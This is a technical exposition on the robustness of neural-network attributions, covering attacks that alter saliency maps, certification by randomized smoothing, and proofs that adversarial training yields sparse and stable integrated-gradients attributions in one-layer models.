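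The surfaces of a ReLU network have kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with the softplus function $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows and whose second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. Their bound on the curvature is proportional to $\beta$, so they propose keeping the original network for classification but computing the explanation from a copy with a small $\beta$, around 1. This made explanations harder to manipulate in their experiments, though the explanations then describe the softplus copy rather than the original network.

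The same idea appears in the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$. A linear model has $H = 0$, so its gradient never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a one-layer network $g(w \cdot x)$, where the change in each feature's gradient, as a fraction of that gradient, is

$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

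Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, $w \cdot \delta$ can reach $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which grows with the number of features. Ghorbani and colleagues call this the simplest model that is open to attack, but the perturbation changes every component of the gradient by the same fraction. The gradient's length changes but its direction does not, so the measures they use, top-$k$ overlap and rank correlation, would not change. The ranking can change only in a more complex model, where the perturbation that most changes the attribution can also be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction.

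For one-layer networks, Bhusal and colleagues derive an upper bound. The gradient at $x$ is $g'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the factor $g'$. That factor changes by at most the largest value of $|g''|$ times the change in $w \cdot x$, which is itself at most $\|w\|_2\|x' - x\|_2$. Therefore

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le \Big(\sup_z |g''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|_2^2\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

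For logistic regression, the supremum is about 0.096. The loan weights have $\|w\|_2^2 = 10$, so a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the gradient of the repayment probability by at most 0.096. IG multiplies the averaged gradient by $x - u$, which changes with the input, so an IG attribution can change even in a linear model. The bound for IG therefore has another term, proportional to the largest slope of $g$.

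Smooth outputs don't guarantee stable gradients. The output of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ never changes by more than the largest change in a feature, but its gradient jumps where $x_1 = x_2$. Methods that use output values are more stable here. The Shapley rule with a zero baseline gives $(0.51, 0.50)$ at the first input and $(0.50, 0.51)$ at the second, an $\ell_1$ change of 0.02 compared with 2.02 for IG. This is consistent with *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill et al., 2022), which proves robustness guarantees for SHAP and other explainers from the local smoothness of the prediction function.

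### The first attacks on attributions

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups searched for image perturbations that change the explanation but not the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found one for a photograph of a bull mastiff. It changed the classifier's probability for the correct breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked completely different.

Ghorbani and colleagues tested such attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, using a pre-trained SqueezeNet network. Their method resembles projected gradient descent, but it maximizes a measure of change in the attribution instead of the classifier's loss. It takes 300 small steps, keeps every pixel within the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and returns the most successful image that still has its original label. One version lowers the importance of the top $k$ pixels, another moves the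 map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version concentrates importance in a chosen region. One targeted attack moved the focus from a truck to the cloud above it.

Both untargeted attacks reduced top-1,000 overlap and rank correlation far more than random noise of the same size. IG was harder to attack than plain gradients or DeepLIFT. But random noise also lowered both measures considerably. Randomly changing each pixel by plus or minus 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, left an overlap of less than 30% for all three methods. Ghorbani and colleagues report that such noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A low top-1,000 overlap can therefore mean that importance has moved between neighbouring pixels while the map still highlights the same object. The displacement of the centre of mass matched visible changes better.

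Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the explanation match an arbitrary target. They minimised

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the attack must preserve it. They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, with 100 images per method and a few thousand optimisation steps per image. The target was usually the explanation of a different image, so a photograph of a dog could receive the explanation of a cat. All the perturbed images kept their original class, and the median change in the output was of the order of 0.001. For one demonstration they chose a target map that contained the words "this explanation was manipulated".

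### Lower bounds, upper bounds and certificates

A successful attack proves that an attribution is unstable, but a failed attack is only weak evidence of stability because a better search might find a larger change. The change measured at any perturbed input is a lower bound on the worst case. Searching is difficult because a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions. Many attribution methods also have no usable gradient to guide the search and need many calls to the model for each explanation.

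Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next input to try. They allowed 200 evaluations per example for most methods but only 40 for SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed inputs. The smaller budget should, if anything, have made SHAP and LIME look more stable. They still found perturbation-based methods like these less stable than gradient-based ones, so the unequal budgets probably don't explain that result.

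Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by random sampling, and their estimate can be far below the true maximum. In a one-layer network with 10,000 equal weights, the gradient's change depends on how far the weighted sum of the inputs moves. A perturbation with random signs typically moves this sum only a hundredth as far as the worst perturbation of the same $\ell_\infty$ size, because most of the contributions cancel.

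An upper bound has to hold for every permitted perturbation, including those nobody has tried. The curvature bounds are of this type. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives another, on the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad. This bound grows with the model's largest gradient, shrinks as the added noise increases, and doesn't depend on the number of features. The true worst case lies between the change found by the strongest attack and the tightest upper bound, which can be far apart.

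Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. Earlier certificates bounded one score for the whole image, such as top-$k$ overlap. The new method first reduces an attribution map to two labels, 1 for the top $K$% of pixels and 0 for the rest. It then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times and recomputes the labels each time. If a pixel's label has a probability above a threshold $\tau$ under this noise, the method certifies the pixel. Otherwise it abstains. The certificate covers perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length below

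$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The default values $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$ give $R \approx 0.10$. Shifting the image by 0.10 moves the centre of the noise by 0.67 standard deviations, which can lower a probability of 75% to 50% but no further. A certified pixel therefore keeps its label in a majority of noisy copies. Since the method estimates the probabilities from 100 samples, the guarantee comes with 99.9% confidence.

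The guarantee covers only the smoothed two-label map, so it does not limit how much the original attribution values change. The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of one grey level out of 255 in every value of the photograph already has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.5. The perturbations that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed at $\varepsilon = 8$ could reach about 12.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. On ResNet-18, with attributions computed at the input layer, the certified share was close to zero for plain gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and IG. It was much higher for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the layers by fixed rules. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, had the highest share.

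A low certified share does not necessarily mean that an attribution is unstable, because the certification procedure also abstains when it has too few samples. At $\tau = 0.95$ the share fell to zero for every method. This was unavoidable with 100 samples, because even if all 100 give the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on that label's probability is only $0.001^{1/100} \approx 0.93$.

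### Stable attributions, sparse attributions and constant ones

Four small models, each with four features, show that input gradients can be sparse, stable, both or neither. The last column gives the largest $\ell_1$ change in the gradient between neighbouring inputs, including inputs on opposite sides of a kink.

| Model | Gradient | Gini index | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)/4$ | always (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) | 0 | 0 |
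| $x_1$ | always (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 |
| $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 2 |
| $\lvert x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4\rvert/4$ | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) or (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¼) | 0 | 2 |

Sparsity and stability need separate measurements because an attribution can have one without the other. The gradient of the average of four features is perfectly stable but as dense as possible. The gradient of the maximum of two features is as sparse as possible, but a tiny change in the input can switch it completely from one feature to the other. Evidence that adversarial training makes attributions sparser is therefore not evidence that it makes them more stable.

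An attribution method can also easily be perfectly stable without explaining anything. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that returns the same vector for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, whatever the model does. Anani and colleagues found a case close to this in ResNet-18. When they computed plain gradients and guided backpropagation at the final layer instead of the input, the certified share was very high because both methods produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. These maps did no better than chance at locating the right picture in a grid of four.

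An unstable attribution can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that a saliency map before an attack and the very different map after it can both be accurate measures of the network's local sensitivity, and they trace the fragility to the network. For example, the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps where the two features are equal because the output depends on a different feature on each side.

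## Why adversarial training produces sparse attributions in one-layer networks

For one-layer networks, Chalasani and colleagues prove a theorem about how adversarial training changes the weights of strong and weak features, and derive a formula that links the weights to the integrated-gradients (IG) attributions.

### The worst perturbation and the loss it causes

The analysis covers losses of the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is non-decreasing and convex. The product $y\,w\cdot x$ is the margin, which is positive when the model classifies $x$ correctly and large when it does so confidently. Examples include logistic loss, with $g(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, and the hinge loss of support vector machines, with $g(z) = \max(0, 1+z)$.

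As with logistic regression, the perturbation $\delta = -y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the most that the budget allows. Because $g$ is non-decreasing, the smallest margin gives the largest loss, so the same perturbation is the worst one for every loss of this form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y; w) = g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

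Differentiating this loss gives the direction in which gradient descent moves each weight:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)\,\big(y x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big)$$

The term $y x_i$ moves the weight towards agreement with the label, and $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$ moves it towards zero. The factor $g'$ is the same for every feature. It is large for examples the model gets wrong under attack and small for those it classifies correctly by a wide margin. Natural training lacks the second term, so nothing pulls the weights towards zero.

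### The effect of one training step

To say which features are weak, Chalasani and colleagues first shift each feature so that the midpoint between its two class means is zero. The strength of the feature is then

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}(y x_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathbb{E}(x_i \mid y = 1) - \mathbb{E}(x_i \mid y = -1)\big]$$

If income averages 0.7 among applicants who repay and 0.5 among those who default, its strength is 0.1. After the shift, $y x_i$ has the same mean $a_i$ in both classes, a condition used in the proof. Centring on the overall mean would achieve this only when the two classes are equally common.

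Theorem 3.1 of the paper concerns the expected change $\bar\Delta_i$ in a weight after one step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate 1. Write $\bar g'$ for the average of $g'$ over the data. If $w_i = 0$, the expected change is $\bar g' a_i$, so the weight starts to grow in the right direction. If $w_i \ne 0$, then

$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\bar\Delta_i \le \bar g'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

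provided the feature is independent of all the others given the label. The left side is positive when the weight moves away from zero. A weight with the correct sign shrinks on average if the feature's strength is below $\varepsilon$, and a weight with the wrong sign shrinks even faster. If the strength exceeds $\varepsilon$, a small weight with the correct sign grows, because the bound becomes an equality as the weight approaches zero.

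For the proof, let $Z = y x_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon$, the amount that each unit of $|w_i|$ adds to the margin after the attack. Collect the contributions of all the other features in $V$. The expected change in the size of the weight is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,g'(V - |w_i| Z)\big]$$

Because $g$ is convex, $g'$ never decreases as its argument increases, so a larger $Z$ goes with a smaller $g'$. When two quantities move in opposite directions, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages, which here is $\bar g'(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i) - \varepsilon)$. Conditional independence rules out an association between $Z$ and $V$ that could reverse this inequality, and the shift of the features ensures that the label doesn't create one either.

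The full theorem applies to a group $S$ of features. The features in $S$ may depend on each other, but given the label they must be independent of everything outside the group. With averages weighted by the size of the weights,

$$a_S^w = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i a_i}{\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|}, \qquad \bar\Delta_S^w = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} w_i \bar\Delta_i}{\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|}, \qquad \bar\Delta_S^w \le \bar g'\,(a_S^w - \varepsilon)$$

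For small steps, the sum $\sum_{i\in S} w_i\bar\Delta_i$ is half the change in the squared Euclidean length of the group's weights. A negative bound therefore means the group shrinks as a whole, though individual weights in it may still grow.

### A strong feature and a weak one

Suppose two features take only the values 1 and −1. The first agrees with the label 90% of the time and the second 52.5%, and the two are independent given the label. Their strengths are $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and $0.525 - 0.475 = 0.05$. The table shows the expected weights under logistic loss with learning rate 1, for natural training and for adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.1.

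| | Natural training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After one step | (0.400, 0.025) | (0.400, 0.025) |
| After two steps | (0.701, 0.040) | (0.666, −0.003) |
| At the optimum | (2.20, 0.100) | (2.17, 0) |

Both methods take the same first step, because an adversary cannot exploit a model whose weights are all zero. In the second step, natural training increases the weak weight by another 0.015. Under adversarial training, $\bar g'$ is 0.431, so the theorem guarantees an expected decrease of at least $0.431 \times (0.1 - 0.05) \approx 0.022$. The actual expected decrease is 0.028, slightly more than the weight itself.

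The weak weight has overshot zero, and the next step will push it back up. With a fixed learning rate, it will keep oscillating near zero. Chalasani and colleagues point out that $\bar g'$ tends to be largest early in training, when the model makes the most errors, so both the growth and the shrinkage weaken later.

### The best weight for a weak feature

The theorem covers one expected step, so it does not show where training ends. Chalasani and colleagues studied single steps because they considered the optimum quite hard to analyse. However, a short convexity argument gives the optimum for a conditionally independent feature, at least when $g$ is differentiable.

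The expected adversarial loss is convex in the weights. Fix all the other weights at any values, set $w_i = 0$, and let $M$ be the resulting argument of $g$. Since $w_i = 0$, $M$ does not contain $x_i$. Raising $w_i$ slightly above zero changes the argument at the rate $\varepsilon - y x_i$, and lowering it below zero changes the argument at the rate $\varepsilon + y x_i$. The expected loss therefore changes at the rates

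$$\mathbb{E}\big[g'(M)(\varepsilon - y x_i)\big] = \bar g'(\varepsilon - a_i) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[g'(M)(\varepsilon + y x_i)\big] = \bar g'(\varepsilon + a_i)$$

where conditional independence allows the factoring. If $\bar g' > 0$, neither rate is negative exactly when $|a_i| \le \varepsilon$. In the terms of convex analysis, zero then lies in the subgradient, which here is the interval from $\bar g'(-a_i - \varepsilon)$ to $\bar g'(-a_i + \varepsilon)$. A convex function that doesn't decrease in either direction from a point has its minimum there, so the best weight is exactly zero. This holds whatever the other weights are, so it also holds at the joint optimum.

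Natural training has $\varepsilon = 0$, so it gives such a feature zero weight only if the feature's strength is exactly zero. In the example, natural training gives the weak feature a weight of 0.100. Adversarial training reduces that weight to zero and barely changes the strong feature's weight.

If all features are conditionally independent, adversarial training keeps exactly those whose strength exceeds $\varepsilon$. A simple filter that discards features weakly associated with the label before training would select the same ones. Chalasani and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a filter does not guarantee robustness, that each new threshold requires repeating the data preparation, and that it is unclear how to remove single values of a categorical feature. These points mostly concern convenience and do not show that adversarial training would choose better features.

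### Dependent features

The filter and adversarial training can disagree when features depend on each other. Suppose the first feature is $0.8y + n$ and the second is $n$, where $n$ is noise that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the label. The second feature has a strength of zero, which is below $\varepsilon$, so the filter would drop it. But the first feature alone has the wrong sign half the time, while the difference between the two is always $0.8y$. With weights $(1, -1)$ and a budget of 0.1, the adversary can reduce the margin only from 0.8 to 0.6. Adversarial training therefore keeps the second feature.

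Conditional independence fails badly for images. In a handwritten 3, a bright pixel usually has bright neighbours, and knowing that the digit is a 3 does not remove this dependence. The group version of the theorem allows dependence within a group, but in a photograph the whole image may be the only group that certainly qualifies. The theorem then bounds the change in the overall size of the weights but does not determine which pixels lose weight. So even for logistic regression on images, it gives a reason to expect sparsity but does not guarantee it.

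### More than two classes

For three or more classes, Chalasani and colleagues train one classifier per class to separate that class from the rest, and add up the classifiers' losses. A single perturbation then has to attack all of these classifiers. Darkening a pixel may raise the loss of the classifier for 3s but lower the loss of the one for 8s. When the perturbation lowers a classifier's loss, $\varepsilon$ enters that classifier's update with the opposite sign and the earlier proof no longer works.

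Theorem E.1 reaches a similar bound for single weights by adding assumptions:

- All features must be conditionally independent of one another, given whether the example belongs to class $i$. Features that are independent within every class will usually fail this test, because "not class $i$" mixes several classes with different averages.
- For every classifier, the two averages of a feature, in class $i$ and in the rest, must be equal in size and opposite in sign.
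- No feature value may fall in a small gap just above $\varepsilon$, and a certain function of the data and the current weights must average exactly zero. Since the weights change, this has to hold again at every step.

Chalasani and colleagues argue that the last assumption is less restrictive than it looks, but the assumption about averages is a bigger problem. Take three equally common classes in which a feature has means $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$. The assumption requires $2\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \mu_3 = 0$ for the first classifier and $\mu_1 + 2\mu_2 + \mu_3 = 0$ for the second. Subtracting gives $\mu_1 = \mu_2$. By the same argument, all three means are equal and therefore zero, so every feature has a strength of zero for every classifier. Shifting the features separately for each classifier would avoid this, but the theorem as written uses the same features for all of them. The theorem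 therefore adds little support to the two-class result.

### From sparse weights to sparse attributions

A one-layer network computes $F(x) = A(w\cdot x)$, where $A$ is a differentiable function such as the sigmoid. Its gradient with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i A'(w\cdot x)$. Substituting this into the definition of IG gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,u) = (x_i - u_i)\,w_i \int_0^1 A'\big(w\cdot(u + \alpha(x-u))\big)\,d\alpha$$

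The integral is the same for every feature, so the attributions are proportional to $(x_i - u_i)w_i$. By completeness they must add up to $F(x) - F(u)$, which determines the constant. The result is Lemma 4.1 of the paper:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x,u) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x-u)\odot w}{(x-u)\cdot w}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the denominator is zero, the input and the baseline have the same score and the integral is simply $A'(w\cdot x)$.

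For example, suppose $w = (2, 0.1)$, which is close to the naturally trained weights in the table, and both features are 1 above the baseline. With a sigmoid output and a baseline score of 0, the output rises from 0.5 to $\sigma(2.1) \approx 0.891$. The attributions divide this increase of 0.391 in the ratio 2 to 0.1, which gives about 0.372 and 0.019. If adversarial training sets the second weight to zero, the second attribution is zero for every input and every baseline.

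Each zero weight therefore produces a zero IG attribution, so sparse weights give sparse attributions. However, the Gini index of the attributions does not always match that of the weights, because it also depends on how far each feature is from the baseline. If the two features in the example were 0.05 and 1 above the baseline, both products would be 0.1 and the attributions would be equal. The sigmoid does not affect the index because it scales all the attributions by the same factor.

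### Comparison with an $\ell_1$ penalty

An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the natural training loss, which pulls each non-zero weight towards zero with a constant force $\lambda$. Adversarial training puts the norm inside $g$ instead, so each example contributes a pull of

$$\varepsilon\,g'\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big)$$

Under logistic loss, this pull is $0.5\varepsilon$ for an example whose margin after the attack is 0, but about $0.007\varepsilon$ for one whose margin is 5. Under hinge loss, it is zero once the margin after the attack exceeds 1. Most of the pull towards sparsity therefore comes from examples that the model gets wrong or only just gets right.

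This changes which features keep nonzero weights. The same argument about the optimum applies to the $\ell_1$ penalty, where a feature's weight is zero when $\bar g'|a_i| \le \lambda$, so the cut-off for its strength $|a_i|$ is $\lambda/\bar g'$. That cut-off depends on how well the model fits the data. In adversarial training, $\bar g'$ multiplies both sides of the condition and cancels, so the cut-off is $\varepsilon$ regardless of fit.

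In the two-feature example, an $\ell_1$ penalty removes the weak feature once $\lambda$ reaches 0.0094, and at that value it reduces the strong weight from 2.20 to 2.10. Adversarial training removes the weak feature once the perturbation budget reaches 0.05, and it leaves the strong weight at 2.18. The difference is small, which fits with Chalasani and colleagues' finding that the two methods produced similarly sparse logistic regression models.

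The fading pull is a disadvantage when the model can classify every training example correctly even under attack. Doubling all the weights then doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss, so the weights can grow without limit. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty prevents this. With hinge loss, training can stop at zero loss while weak features still have nonzero weights. A weight of zero would be equally good for a conditionally independent weak feature, but training may not find it.

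### The lasso and linear regression

Later work has studied the same effect mostly in linear regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared error. The best-known sparse method there is the lasso, which minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|w\|_1$. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) already compared its cost function with that of adversarial training. For regression, the worst perturbation always increases the absolute error by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training minimises

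$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n\big(|y_k - w\cdot x_k| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expand the square. This gives the mean squared error, a term in $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$, and an $\ell_1$ penalty of

$$2\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^n|y_k - w\cdot x_k|$$

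Apart from the $\varepsilon^2$ term, this is a lasso whose penalty is proportional to the model's average absolute error. As in classification, the penalty weakens when the model fits well.

Ribeiro and colleagues show when the match with the lasso is exact. If the features have mean zero, all the outputs are positive and the weights are small enough, every error $y_k - w\cdot x_k$ is positive. The average absolute error then equals the average output, which does not depend on the weights, so the adversarial solution is also a lasso solution for some $\lambda$. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables, the two methods gave almost the same weights, including zeros, over the whole range of penalties. Ribeiro and colleagues observed this sparsity on one dataset but did not prove it.

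They also prove that all the weights are zero exactly when

$$\varepsilon \ge \max_i \frac{\big|\sum_k y_k x_{k,i}\big|}{\sum_k |y_k|}$$

where $x_{k,i}$ is feature $i$ of example $k$. For labels of 1 and −1, the right side is the largest feature strength in the sample. The same threshold applies to logistic regression, and here conditional independence is unnecessary. When all the weights are zero, $g'$ is the same for every example, so it factors out of the average anyway. In the two-feature example, a budget of 0.8 would remove both features and leave a useless model.

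At small budgets, adversarial training behaves differently from the lasso. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every budget below a threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. The lasso reaches that solution only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Finding the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is a linear program, which always has a solution with at most $n$ non-zero weights, where $n$ is the number of examples. With 60 examples and 200 features, at least 140 weights can therefore be zero. But a model that fits noisy training data perfectly also fits the noise, so the features with non-zero weights need not be the relevant ones.

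The main practical advantage of adversarial training over the lasso is that the choice of budget does not depend on the noise level. A good $\lambda$ must grow with the noise level, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the penalty contains the average absolute error, which grows with the noise automatically. Xie and Huo show that if only $s$ of $p$ features matter and the budget is of order $\sqrt{\ln p / n}$, the squared prediction error is of order $s\ln p/n$. Up to a logarithmic factor, no method can do better in the worst case. The error bound requires Gaussian noise and a standard condition that limits how strongly features may overlap. It does not establish that any weight is exactly zero.

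### Exact zeros in finite samples

Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, prove a result about exact zeros for linear and logistic regression. They let the budget shrink with the sample size $n$ as $\varepsilon = \eta/\sqrt{n}$, for a constant $\eta$. If the true weights of some features are zero, the probability that adversarial training sets all of them to exactly zero stays positive as the sample grows. Under $\ell_2$ and other $\ell_p$ budgets with $1 < p < \infty$, that probability goes to zero. This is because the $\ell_\infty$ budget puts the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights in the training loss, which has a sharp corner wherever a weight is zero, while the other budgets use norms without such corners.

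The probability that all irrelevant weights are zero can be small, even though it is positive. One of Xie and Huo's simulations has ten independent standard normal features, seven of them irrelevant, and uses $\eta = 1$. Their limiting distribution implies that an irrelevant weight is zero when a standard normal variable falls within $\eta\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ of zero, which happens about 57% of the time. All seven are zero only about 2% of the time, or about 89% with $\eta = 3$. Xie and Huo prove that, at this rate, the set of non-zero weights remains wrong with positive probability however large the sample becomes.

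They also conclude that a budget that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ cannot produce zeros, because the rescaled weights then converge to a fixed limit instead of a random one. This conclusion is probably too strong, because the fixed limit can itself be zero. With independent standard normal features, their limiting objective for an irrelevant weight reduces to $u^2/2 + \eta r|u|$, where $u$ is the rescaled weight and $r$ is a positive constant, and this is smallest at $u = 0$. The optimum condition for classification likewise implies that a larger budget removes more features.

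Their own remedy is to train naturally first and then adversarially, letting the adversary change feature $i$ by up to $\varepsilon/|\hat w_i|$, where $\hat w_i$ is the feature's weight from natural training. Features that natural training barely uses therefore face much larger perturbations, and the probability of selecting exactly the right features goes to 1. In a logistic regression simulation with 10,000 examples, the estimation error of the weights was 0.014, compared with 0.032 for ordinary adversarial training at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

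Many training procedures also use weight decay, which penalises the squared weights. Lunk and colleagues study the limit in which the budget and the weight decay both go to zero at the same rate. Among equally accurate linear classifiers, training then selects the one with the smallest $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$, where $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. The $\ell_2$ term favours spreading weight over related features, but it doesn't remove the corners of the $\ell_1$ norm, so individual weights can still be zero.

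The optimiser also affects whether the zeros appear in practice, as the overshooting in the two-feature example suggests. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) rewrite the problem so that each gradient step ends with a projection. The projection reduces the magnitude of every weight by the same amount and sets any weight with a smaller magnitude than that to exactly zero. They tested a related solver for regression on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, using a default budget chosen without cross-validation. The model explained 35% of the variance in the trait it predicted, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

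## When training for stable attributions equals adversarial training

For sparsity, Chalasani and colleagues describe only what one step of adversarial training does to the weights on average. For stability, they prove an exact equality. They add to the natural loss a penalty for unstable attributions, and Theorem 5.1 of their paper shows that in a one-layer network the total is the adversarial loss:

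$$L(x,y;w) + \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L_y}(x,x')\big\|_1 \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;w)$$

Here $L_y$ is the loss as a function of the input, with the label $y$ held fixed. The integrated gradients $\mathrm{IG}^{L_y}(x,x')$ divide the difference in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the features. Either input can be the baseline, since swapping them only flips the signs. In what follows $x$ is the baseline, so a positive attribution means that the change in that feature raised the loss.

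The loss must have the form $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$ with $g$ convex and non-decreasing, as in the sparsity theorem, but the data can be anything, and the features need not be independent. The equality holds for every example and every weight vector, so the two training objectives are the same function of the weights, with the same gradients and the same optimum. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved the same equality for differentiable losses and used the penalty to train deep networks.

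### The proof

Write $\Delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation, $z = -y\,w\cdot x$ for the argument of $g$ at the original input, and $t = -y\,w\cdot\Delta$ for the change in that argument. The closed form of IG for one-layer networks, applied to the loss, gives each feature the attribution

$$-y\,w_i\Delta_i\cdot\frac{g(z+t)-g(z)}{t}$$

The fraction is the slope of the chord that joins two points on the graph of $g$, one at $z$ and one at $z+t$. It is the same for every feature, and it is never negative because $g$ is non-decreasing. The absolute values of the attributions therefore add up to

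$$\frac{g(z+t)-g(z)}{t}\;\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$$

The sum $\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$ is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and it reaches this value whenever every feature moves by the full $\varepsilon$, in either direction. The chord slope never decreases as $t$ grows, because $g$ is convex. The largest possible $t$ is also $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, but only the adversary's worst perturbation, $\Delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)$, reaches it. This perturbation maximises both factors at once. The sum then equals $t$ and cancels the denominator, so the penalty is

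$$g(z+\varepsilon\|w\|_1) - g(z)$$

Adding the natural loss $g(z)$ leaves $g(z+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$, which is the adversarial loss. (If $t=0$ there is no chord, and the derivative $g'(z)$ takes its place. By convexity it is no larger than the slope of any chord with positive $t$.)

The result relies on completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the change in loss. In a one-layer network, the worst perturbation moves every feature in a direction that raises the loss, so no attributions cancel and their $\ell_1$ norm equals the rise in loss.

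### An example with two features

For weights $w = (2,-1)$ and an input $x = (1, 0.5)$ with label $y = 1$, the score is 1.5 and the natural logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1.5}) = 0.2014$. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, the worst perturbation lowers the first feature and raises the second, giving $x' = (0.9, 0.6)$, a score of 1.2 and an adversarial loss of 0.2633. The table shows all four ways to move both features by the full budget.

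| Perturbed input | Change in loss | Attribution of feature 1 | Attribution of feature 2 | $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.0619 | 0.0412 | 0.0206 | 0.0619 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.0190 | 0.0380 | −0.0190 | 0.0570 |
| (1.1, 0.6) | −0.0175 | −0.0350 | 0.0175 | 0.0525 |
| (1.1, 0.4) | −0.0484 | −0.0323 | −0.0161 | 0.0484 |

In every row, $\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i| = 0.3$, so the norms differ only because the chord slope falls from 0.206 in the first row to 0.161 in the last. The first feature's attribution and weight are always twice the second's in absolute value. The first row has the largest norm, 0.0619, and adding it to the natural loss gives the adversarial loss of 0.2633. In the second row, the loss rises by only 0.0190 because the two attributions partly cancel, but their norm is almost as large as in the first row.

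### Which assumptions the equality needs

The equality also holds when $g$ is convex but sometimes decreasing, like the squared error in linear regression. The steepest chord then lies at one of the two extremes, $t = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$ or $t = -\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. By convexity, any fall in the loss at one extreme is no larger than the rise at the other, so the penalty still equals the largest rise in loss.

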